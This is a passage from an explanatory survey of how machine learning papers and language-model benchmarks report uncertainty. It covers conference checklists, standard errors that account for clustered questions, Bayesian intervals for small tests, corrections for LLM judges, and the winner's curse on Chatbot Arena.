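The figures for ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, come from a text search. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) reports that 11 of the 194 accepted papers (6%) contained the phrase "confidence interval" and 11 others contained a term such as "p-value" or "t-test". The search missed any paper that printed ± after its scores without using one of these phrases, and it counted papers that mentioned a t-test without running one. Most of the gap between 6% at ICLR and 32% at NeurIPS could therefore come from searching the ICLR papers for phrases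 but reading the NeurIPS papers.

Significance tests were more common in language research. At ACL 2017, the main conference in computational linguistics, 63 of the 180 experimental long papers reported one. Of those 63, 21 did not name the test and 6 used an unsuitable one, so at most 36 papers, a fifth of the 180, named a suitable test. Salzberg's complaint about multiple comparisons still applied twenty years later. Of 110 papers that used several datasets and should have corrected for multiple comparisons, 3 did. In TACL, a journal in the same field, 18 of 33 experimental papers reported a test, and every named test was suitable.

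A count of zero can also depend on the counting rule. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, found no measure of uncertainty and no significance test in ten papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Five were the most cited papers of 2016 to 2020, and he drew the other five at random from the 200 most cited. Even for those 200 papers, the random five give a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 43% for the share with error bars. Trosten was also the only person who judged the ten papers. The most cited of them, the ResNet paper, gives a mean and standard deviation for one network on CIFAR-10, so a reader who accepted any range anywhere in a paper would have counted it as reporting uncertainty.

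Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux asked authors about their experiments instead of reading the papers. Their *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* and its accompanying summary report that authors typically had four results for each model on each task, and that about half used a different random seed for each experiment. Fewer than half of the authors replied, and those who had repeated their experiments may have been more likely to reply. The survey suggests that many authors had the data for a rough error bar, though four runs give only a poor estimate of the spread. It doesn't show how many of them reported a range in their papers.

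### The decline of testing in translation papers

One survey measures change over time, because its annotators applied the same rule to every year. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 papers that compared at least two translation systems. They counted a paper as using significance testing if it tested at least one difference in scores. The share of papers that did so was highest in 2011, at 65.0%, and dropped sharply from 2016. The height of the peak may be partly chance, because only 40 of the papers date from 2011, but the survey has about a hundred papers for each of the last three years.

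Over the same period, authors increasingly copied their rivals' scores. Marie and colleagues found that copying was rare before 2015 but appeared in nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020, which ruled out a paired test for those comparisons. The survey of dataset concentration from 2015 to 2020 didn't measure copying, but these figures do for at least one field. Copying can't explain the whole decline, because more than 60% of the papers in 2019 and 2020 had no copied scores in their comparisons, and their authors could have tested the differences.

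The software may also have mattered. Around 2016, neural networks replaced the older statistical systems in translation research. Moses, a widely used toolkit for the older systems, included a program for the paired bootstrap test, which redraws the test sentences just as the PASCAL VOC organisers redrew images. Researchers who moved to new toolkits may have stopped using the program because it no longer came with their software. This explanation fits the timing, but it is an inference.

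Without a significance test, authors judged differences in BLEU translation scores by their size, which can be badly misleading. Marie and colleagues took the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a much larger difference than most papers claim as progress, but it was not significant under the bootstrap test. About 37% of the redrawn test sets don't contain the damaged sentence, and in those the two outputs are identical. A gap of only 1.1 points between the original system and a real competitor was significant because it came from many sentences.

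In the same experiments, the difference between the two real systems was not significant on a second metric, chrF, and their order was reversed. A significance test can show that a difference in BLEU is unlikely to be chance, but not that BLEU measures the right thing. Marie and colleagues also raised the score of the same translation from 25.5 to 27.8 by changing how the text was split into tokens and how punctuation was treated. An author who copies a competitor's score without knowing these settings could mistake such a difference for an improvement.

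### How Bean and colleagues reached 16%

Most of these surveys cover papers that propose methods. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers that introduce language model benchmarks, whose authors might be expected to take more interest in measurement. They started with 46,114 articles from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS between 2018 and 2024, and from three computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024. They then searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles.

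GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then removed articles that were off topic, introduced no benchmark with results, or needed other kinds of data, such as audio. Its F1 score was 84% on 50 articles that people had also labelled, so it probably discarded some eligible papers and kept some ineligible ones. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 articles by hand and kept 445. Any eligible papers the model discarded would bias the final percentage only if they reported uncertainty more or less often than the papers that were kept.

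One expert read each article and answered a fixed set of questions about it. A second expert converted the answers into a simplified list of options, and the first confirmed the result. In 16.0% of the articles (about 71), the authors used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results.

To check the coding, the team had 46 randomly chosen articles reviewed twice. They measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for the agreement that random answers would produce. If two reviewers agree on a share p of the articles and each question has q possible answers,

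κ = (p − 1/q)/(1 − 1/q)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would give. The average over 30 questions was 0.524. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to agreement on 76% of articles.

Errors at that rate could matter much more than sampling error, which the simple formula puts at ±3.4 points. If each reviewer classified articles correctly 86% of the time, two reviewers would agree on about 76% of them. If only 3% of the articles reported uncertainty, those reviewers would still mark about 16% as doing so, most of them by mistake. The real error rate is probably lower, because it is easier to judge whether a paper gives an interval than, for instance, whether a definition is contested. In the study by Király and colleagues, pairs of reviewers answering a similar question about confidence intervals scored 0.61 to 0.72 on a related kappa.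 Reviewers can also miss an interval that appears in an appendix. The 16.0% is therefore good evidence that a minority of benchmark papers report uncertainty, but it is not precise to a tenth of a point.

### Pineau's checklist and the NeurIPS 2019 programme

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook, co-wrote the 2017 study in which two groups of five identical training runs looked as if they came from different algorithms. In late 2018 she proposed a checklist of what a machine learning paper should report. NeurIPS tried it on the final versions of that year's papers, and in 2019 made it compulsory at submission and for the final version. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment. The conference also encouraged authors to release their code and invited outsiders, many of them students on university courses, to try to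 reproduce accepted papers.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports how authors answered the checklist. They said that 87% of submissions clearly defined the measures or statistics used, but for 36% they answered that error bars were not applicable, which Pineau and colleagues found surprising. Theory papers explain only part of that 36%, since 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. Authors also said that 89% of submissions described how the experiments were run, so at least 25% of all submissions described experiments for which the authors considered error bars inapplicable. Perhaps these authors thought of a test score as a fact about a fixed test set, and so saw no uncertainty in it.

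The checklist also let the organisers compare authors' answers with what reviewers saw. Authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this in 71.5% of those cases. The true accuracy was probably higher, because some reviewers may have missed a link. The organisers had no such check for error bars, which are harder to verify because a reviewer has to decide whether a range is clearly defined and covers the right results.

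About a third of reviewers (34%) said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. For many items, papers with a "yes" had a higher acceptance rate, but Pineau and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the paper's topic. They wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers. The clearest change was in the share of accepted papers that came with code, which rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS had also adopted a separate policy of expecting code with papers on new algorithms, so the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

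The original reproducibility checklist had one item for "clearly defined error bars" and another for reporting results with an average and a measure of variation. Version 2.0, McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, includes error bars only as an example in the second item. An author who gives a standard deviation can now answer "yes" more easily, but no longer has to say separately whether the error bars are clearly defined.

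### What counts as "Yes"

The 2021 NeurIPS checklist had one line on statistics, which asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example with respect to the random seed after running experiments several times. By 2023 authors could also report "other information about the statistical significance" of their experiments. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who led the retest of ImageNet models on new photographs, quotes both versions in *Standard error of what now* (2025). He calls the 2021 question "not the worst question in the world", because it is useful to know whether a result is stable or varies wildly between runs. He objects to the extra statistics that followed, and complains that one of Breiman's two cultures "is trying to strangle the more successful one".

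The guidelines for 2026 are longer but still flexible. Authors should answer "Yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should state which source of variation the bars capture, such as the data split or the starting weights, how they calculated the bars, and whether each bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. They should not use symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

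These instructions address the confusion that Király and colleagues found in 2017. But authors can still choose which source of variation to report. A paper can qualify for a "Yes" by giving either the spread over three seeds or the standard error over the test questions, although each leaves out the variation that the other measures.

Recht's complaint also seems too strong, because authors can answer "No" to the question. *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the conference template, says this is "perfectly acceptable" if they justify it, and gives the example that error bars would take too much computation. The checklist is one factor in the review, but NeurIPS reminded reviewers in its 2026 guidelines for evaluation and dataset papers that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

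Kiruga, Li and colleagues (2026) give almost exactly the template's reason in *UGG*, which presents a five-billion-parameter model that generates video and estimates scene depth and camera position. They answer "No" because repeating the full training would be computationally expensive, and say that they instead support their claims with tests on varied datasets and tasks. As with ImageNet, the computation required justifies leaving out the variation between training runs, but not a standard error over the test videos. Their model also starts from random noise and can produce several answers for the same video, so they could have measured the variation between those answers without retraining.

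Researchers can do more to measure uncertainty when their experiments need less computing power. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) use only ordinary processors to compare ten ways of predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, on 49 datasets. They answer "Yes" to the checklist question about error bars and cite those from five-fold cross-validation, which Bengio and Grandvalet proved can only be approximate. Their main analysis also uses a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between datasets and gives a range for each effect.

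Both papers show how the checklist helps readers, because NeurIPS publishes the answers with the final paper. A reader of *UGG* can see at once that it has no error bars and can judge the reason given.

A checklist answer can improve without any change to the experiments. In 2024 NeurIPS tested a language-model assistant that commented on authors' checklist answers. Authors who used it more than once almost always revised their answers and made them much longer. The organisers designed it to help authors, and warned that using it to verify answers could tempt authors to polish them without changing the paper.

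### Ten thousand answers from language researchers

Conferences in computational linguistics introduced a similar checklist in 2020, which produced the largest set of answers that anyone has analysed. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined 10,405 submissions to four conferences. Overall, authors answered "yes" to the item on summary statistics for 37.1% of submissions and "not applicable" for about 34%, close to the 36% who had said this of error bars at NeurIPS. The share of "yes" answers varied a great deal:

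| Conference | What the item asked for | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | Expected performance, or mean and variance, for a given number of tuning trials | 23.7% |
| NAACL 2021 | Summary statistics, such as mean, variance or error bars | 45.0% |
| ACL 2021 | Expected performance, or mean and variance, for a given number of tuning trials | 32.0% |
| EMNLP 2021 | Summary statistics, such as mean, variance or error bars | 51.0% |

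The share more than doubled from EMNLP 2020 to EMNLP 2021, which Magnusson and colleagues attribute to the change of wording. It rose, fell and rose again as the organisers switched between two versions of the item. The broader version in NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* also lets authors answer "yes" if they report only a mean, with no measure of uncertainty. The share differed by 8.3 and 6.0 points between conferences that used the same version. Part of the 6.0-point difference may be because NAACL let authors leave items blank.

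Some authors probably did not read the questions. Authors answered "yes" to every question in 664 submissions (6.4%), and the acceptance rate for these papers was 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that these authors ticked every box to get through the submission form quickly. The organisers had included one item, a clear description of the model, as an attention check, but anyone who ticked every box passed it because "yes" was the expected answer.

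For most checklist items, papers with a "yes" had an above-average acceptance rate. The three exceptions were summary statistics, validation scores and descriptions of new data. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the community may not yet have fully accepted these practices as norms. The results give no sign that reporting uncertainty helps a paper get accepted, but they don't show that reviewers punish error bars either, since papers that report them may differ in other ways. For instance, their authors may be more likely to admit that a gain is small.

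### AAAI, REFORMS and medicine's CONSORT

AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, has required a checklist since 2021. Its questions on statistics are more demanding than the single item on the language researchers' checklist. Authors must say how many runs each result is based on, whether they report variation as well as an average, and whether they used suitable statistical tests to judge improvements. Several computer vision conferences, including CVPR, offered a checklist but, as of 2023, did not collect the answers, so nobody can analyse them.

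Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published the REFORMS guidelines in 2024 for scientists in any field who use machine learning. The guidelines contain 32 questions and call for uncertainty estimates and an explanation of how authors calculated them. STREAM, another reporting standard, covers AI companies' safety reports.

Medicine has used such checklists for much longer. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, including the estimated effect for each main outcome and the precision of that estimate, for example as a 95% confidence interval. Authors also enter the page on which each item appears, so an editor can check it quickly. Magnusson and colleagues recommended that checklist answers in natural language processing similarly refer to sections of the paper and be made public, and ACL planned to introduce this in 2023.

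There is better evidence that CONSORT works. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Turner and colleagues that compared trial reports in journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT. Reports in the endorsing journals were more complete on 22 checklist items. Because the review compared the reports themselves, it didn't rely on authors' descriptions of their own papers. But journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had stricter editors.

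### Whether reporting rose after the checklists

The best evidence that reporting has increased in machine learning comes from language research. Before the checklist was introduced, Dodge and colleagues read 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 and recorded which of its items each paper reported. Magnusson and colleagues compared those results with the checklist answers for papers accepted in 2020 and 2021, and found higher rates for 8 of 10 items, including summary statistics. But the earlier figures come from readers and the later ones from authors, who have a reason to answer "yes". The earlier percentages also have a margin of error of up to ±14 points because they are based on only 50 papers. Rates hardly changed from 2020 to 2021, apart from jumps caused by new wording, so if the checklist did raise reporting, most of the increase had happened by the first conference that used it.

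Any increase in reporting could have causes other than the checklists. The studies that retrained models many times appeared between 2017 and 2021, in the same years as the first checklists, and would have given authors a reason to report variation even if no conference had asked them to. To separate the effect of the checklists from that of the studies, the same readers would have to apply one rule to papers from before and after 2019, at conferences with and without a compulsory checklist. Marie and colleagues came closest with their consistent count, but it ended in 2020, the year EMNLP introduced its checklist.

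Reporting of uncertainty may well have risen somewhat, but the evidence is too weak to credit checklists with more than a small part of the rise. Checklists can't have affected benchmark papers enough to make error bars normal. By 2021, at least five of the six conferences that Bean and colleagues searched had used a checklist that mentioned variation or error bars. At most 14 of the 445 benchmark papers date from before 2020, yet about five in six of the 445 still compared models without any estimate of uncertainty.

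## Statistics for language model benchmarks, 2020 to 2026

Most benchmark papers left out uncertainty even as it grew. An ImageNet score came from 50,000 images, so its 95% margin was about ±0.4 points. After OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, developers increasingly trained one large model and tested it on dozens of benchmarks without retraining it for each. Many of the newer benchmarks are small because good questions are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems and needed more than 60 mathematicians, and MLE-bench, which consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. A model that succeeds on half of those 75 has a 95% margin of about ±11 points.

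A language model's answers add variation of their own, but an evaluator can measure this, like the sampling error, without retraining the model.

### Miller's standard errors

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, published his recommendations in November 2024. His first recommendation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores follows roughly a bell curve, whatever the individual scores look like. The standard error is then

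s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions. For right-or-wrong answers this is practically the same as the simple formula. It also works when answers can earn partial credit, where the simple formula gives too wide a range. If a model got exactly half a mark on each of 198 questions, the simple formula would give a margin of ±7 points, although the scores did not vary at all.

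Miller praised Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models as a rare exception for giving confidence intervals, but he found both kinds of error in those intervals. The report used the simple formula throughout, which made the intervals too wide for tests with partial credit and probably too narrow for reading tests that ask several questions about each passage.

### Questions that come in groups

A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so these questions are not independent. Suppose a test has 20 passages with ten questions each, and a model gets 160 of the 200 questions right. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences and treats the passages as the independent units. If all the passages have the same number of questions, it can be written as

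√(ΣD²)/n

where D is the number of right answers on a passage minus the average number per passage, here eight.

If the model got all ten questions right on half of the passages and six right on the other half, D is +2 or −2 for every passage. The sum of D² is 20 × 4 = 80, and the standard error is √80/200, or 4.5 points. If it got every question right on 16 passages and every question wrong on the other four, the standard error is 8.9 points. A test with 20 independent questions would give the same standard error, because the other nine questions on each passage added no information.

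Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
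| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

Grouping made a large difference on DROP and hardly any on RACE-H, so the number of questions per passage is not enough to predict the effect. Programming benchmarks can have the same problem. SWE-bench takes its tasks from only 12 software projects, and a model may be better at some projects than others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about using earlier results to plan how precise such an evaluation will be.

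### Repeated answers and the size of a test

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Miller uses an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. One third of the variance then comes from which questions are drawn, and two thirds from randomness in the answers. Taking two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and taking four halves it, but taking more can never reduce it by more than two thirds. With ten answers to each of 198 questions, the correct margin of error is ±4.4 points, whereas treating the 1,980 answers as independent would give ±2.2.

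The same example explains his warning against forcing the model to give its most likely answer. On true-or-false questions, the model then always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. This triples the variance from the draw of questions, which cancels the reduction from removing randomness in the answers, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce the variance. If the model answers with a single word, an evaluator can instead use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the score.

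To plan a test, Miller calculates how many questions would detect a gap of size δ between two models 80% of the time:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true gap varies from question to question, σ² is the variance of each model's answers to one question, and K is the number of answers per question. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. From this Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That can be too few when a model's answers to the same question vary. With σ² = 1/6 for each model, as in his other example, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 questions with one answer each, or about 1,260 with ten.

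He also suggests that developers publish the correlation between two models' scores, which would help outsiders who don't have the question-by-question results. In the GPQA Diamond example, the two standard errors are 2.9 and 2.6 points and the correlation is 0.67. The standard error of the paired difference is then

√(2.9² + 2.6² − 2 × 0.67 × 2.9 × 2.6) ≈ 2.2

which is the same value as the full paired calculation gives.

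### When a test has too few questions

Bowyer and colleagues accept that evaluations need error bars but argue that Miller's method gives intervals that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their main simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies at random and generated 200 simulated tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals, which many evaluators use instead, were also too narrow. The older Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

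The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the Bayesian interval is 84% to 99.9% and the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%, while Miller's formula gives an interval of zero width.

The clustered standard error failed on small tests too. If the model in the reading example had happened to get eight questions right on each of the 20 passages, every D would be zero and so would the standard error. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals of the right width at every test size.

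The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method, because it drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as Miller's. Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better, but the starting assumption affects this probability more than it affects the intervals. For the 14-to-6 split on GPQA Diamond, a flat starting assumption gives a 96% probability that the second model is better, which sounds much stronger than the p-value of 12% from the same 20 questions.

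### Noise from training and noise from questions

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared sampling error with the effect of the random seed. They trained ten seven-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their starting weights, and tested them on 13 benchmarks at 21 points during training. The 95% margin was ±8.3 points on COPA (100 questions) and ±4.0 points on HumanEval (164 questions).

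They report that the variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% margin. But they measured the seeds by one standard deviation, while a 95% margin is about two standard errors. Dividing the margins by 1.96 makes the two comparable:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error from the draw of questions | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
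| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On this basis, seeds caused more variation than the draw of questions in five of the 14 results (MMLU appears in two formats), all on benchmarks with more than 3,600 questions. The questions are the main source of noise on small tests, but on a large test, an interval based only on the questions can leave out more than half of the variance that matters when comparing training methods.

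Madaan and colleagues also found that scores based on probabilities were much less noisy than counts of correct answers. On HumanEval, using probabilities raised the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation between seeds from 7 to 124. They had less success with item analysis, a method from human examinations that drops questions that don't separate strong candidates from weak ones.

### Reasoning gains that reruns did not confirm

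Noise of this size can look like progress. In early 2025, many groups used reinforcement learning to improve small reasoning models and reported their gains on AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, with ten runs each on the smallest tests. Many of the models were built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. Three versions of Open-RS, whose developers had reported large gains, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The standard deviation between runs was about five to eight points, so none of these differences is significant.

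DeepScaleR still beat its starting model on the 2025 questions, scoring 30.3% compared with 22.3%. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 questions. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not already learned from a stronger model's solutions. One method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

The paper is sometimes harsher than its figures justify. It compares some gains in ten-run averages with the spread of single runs, even though the averages are more precise. For example, it reports no significant improvement for the model STILL-3, although the model's lead of 6.0 points on the 2024 AIME is about 2.6 standard errors of the run-to-run variation. On the 2025 questions, the lead was only 1.7 points, which is small enough to be noise.

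Hardware also changed the scores. The same model's average on the 2024 AIME differed by up to eight points between five computing clusters, and a standard error calculated on any one cluster would not include that difference.

### Why NIST's intervals have different widths

Miller's formulas analyse each model's scores, or each pair's differences, separately. A 2025 talk, *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, called his paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and recommended generalized linear models, which statisticians have used for half a century. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report behind the February 2026 summary, applied an extended version of these models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

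In its simplest form, such a model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that a given language model answers a given question correctly. Each language model has its own ability. The difficulties are treated as random draws from a bell curve, which makes this a mixed model: it combines fixed quantities with random ones. Because all 22 language models answer the same questions, their results together help to estimate how hard each question is.

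The width of an interval depends first on whether it is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The difference is easy to calculate for Miller's example of 198 questions with evenly spread chances of success:

| Answers per question | 95% margin for benchmark accuracy | 95% margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 | ±7.0 |
| 10 | ±1.8 | ±4.4 |
| 100 | ±0.6 | ±4.1 |

Collecting more answers to each question shrinks the margin of error for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions towards zero. The margin for accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark samples also depends on which questions were drawn, and more answers cannot reduce that part.

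The width of the intervals for generalized accuracy also depends on the estimation method. In NIST's comparison on GPQA Diamond, the simple formula gave the widest intervals, using repeated answers gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as that difficulties follow a bell curve. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a small test provides little data for this.

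Mixed models also help an evaluator decide whether to collect more questions or more answers to each question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables about penguins and judging logical arguments. On the penguin task, each model tended to answer a given question consistently, but success varied more between questions. Answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic task, so extra answers would add more precision there, while extra questions would help more on the penguin task.

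### Language models as graders

All these methods assume that someone has graded the answers correctly. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), organisations increasingly rely on automated evaluations, often with a language model as the judge, to compare AI systems. Researchers commonly check such a judge against a small sample of human grades, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this produces too many false positives.

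Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers from each of two systems and passes 70% of the first system's answers and 74% of the second's. The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value just under 0.05. People and the judge then both grade another 100 answers from each system, and they agree on 89 of each 100. For the first system, the judge passes six answers that people failed and fails five that they passed, so it overstates the pass rate by one point. For the second, it passes eight that people failed and fails three that they passed, so it overstates the pass rate by five points. The whole four-point lead may therefore come from a bias in the judge, such as favoring longer answers, and the agreement rate doesn't reveal this because it is the same for both systems.

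Prediction-powered inference uses the human grades to correct the judge:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the answers that people graded

In the example, both systems get a corrected score of 69%. The margin of error for the difference must include the correction's uncertainty, which widens it from ±4 points to about ±10. The sample of 100 human grades per system is too small to show which system is better, although one would have been judged better without the correction.

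Arawjo's simulations found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias is statistically significant. He recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

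His free software, *evalstats*, applies the correction and chooses an interval suited to the size of the test. Like Bowyer and colleagues, he warns against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. The software gives no statistics for fewer than 15. The correction removes the judge's average bias relative to the human graders, but not any bias the graders share.

### Chatbot Arena and the choice of the best score

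One popular leaderboard has printed confidence intervals for years. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, released 100,000 of these votes. The site turns them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their scores R:

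1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes. The intervals come from a bootstrap over the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats models with overlapping intervals as statistically indistinguishable, which is a conservative rule.

Chatbot Arena's confidence intervals show how much a model's score might change with a different sample of votes. They do not account for developers who test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this privately, and that Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

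To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a 95% margin of about ±21, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the intervals were correct. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would have gained several places by luck.

The winner's curse grows stronger as a developer submits more versions, and the confidence interval around the highest score becomes less reliable. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, each with a standard error of 11 points, and publishes only the highest score. That score will be about 22 points too high on average, and its 95% interval will miss the true value about half the time. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the size of Meta's actual gain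 is unknown.

The researchers found other problems that the intervals do not cover. Arena showed some companies' models to users far more often than others, which gave those companies more data to train on. When the researchers trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, which can distort the scores because models no longer face comparable opponents.

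The paper acknowledges that several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main recommendation was that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. Readers could then correct for the number of attempts, which they can't do with only an interval around the winning score.

### An audit of compressed models

A paper that omits statistics may still have used a large enough test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) checked claims that compression leaves a model's accuracy practically unchanged. Compression often means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run.

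Since a nonsignificant difference does not show that two models are equal, such a claim needs an equivalence test. This requires a margin chosen in advance, for example ±2 percentage points, and succeeds if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. If the two models are truly equal, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of success is about

n = 6.18 × d/m²

where m is the margin and d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. Singh took d from 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median was 12%, which gives 1,855 questions for a two-point margin. For GPQA it was lower, but the test would still need 749 questions, far more than the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

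The audit covered 16 claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. Five gave too little information to assess. Ten of the others were based on enough questions for a two-point margin, even if d was at the high end of its usual range. The last, from the paper on the compression method GPTQ, was based on 1,838 questions. A two-point margin would require about 2,010 at that high value of d, but 1,838 would be enough if d were slightly lower.

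The result depends on Singh's choice of a two-point margin, since none of the 16 sources had set one. A one-point margin would have required four times as many questions. An earlier version of the audit used each source's largest reported change as its margin and judged that four claims rested on too few questions, but Singh withdrew that analysis because those changes were results, not standards set in advance. The calculation also assumes no true difference, and any real difference raises the number of questions needed. An evaluation with enough questions could have supported its claim, but the claim may still be false.

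None of the 16 sources released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, and total scores don't show which questions each model got right. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of these the two got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones.

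### What evaluation software prints

Evaluation software often calculates standard errors for its users. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a built-in function for the standard error Miller recommends, and OpenAI's Evals estimates one with the bootstrap. EleutherAI's *lm-evaluation-harness*, which many researchers use to test open models, prints a standard error beside most scores. Singh reports that Kübler and colleagues have added a form of McNemar's test to a widely used harness. An author who publishes only the score from one of these programs has usually left out a standard error that the program had already printed or would have printed after a change to one setting.

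According to Arawjo, two tools for companies that build products on language models, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, gave no measure of uncertainty as of September 2026. Neither did ChainForge, an earlier tool of his own, which draws bar charts without error bars. Users of such tools often write their own tests with a few dozen items, and scores from tests that small are the most uncertain.

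Public records of results often lack the information needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record omitted at least one basic setting, such as the amount of randomness in the model's output. 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

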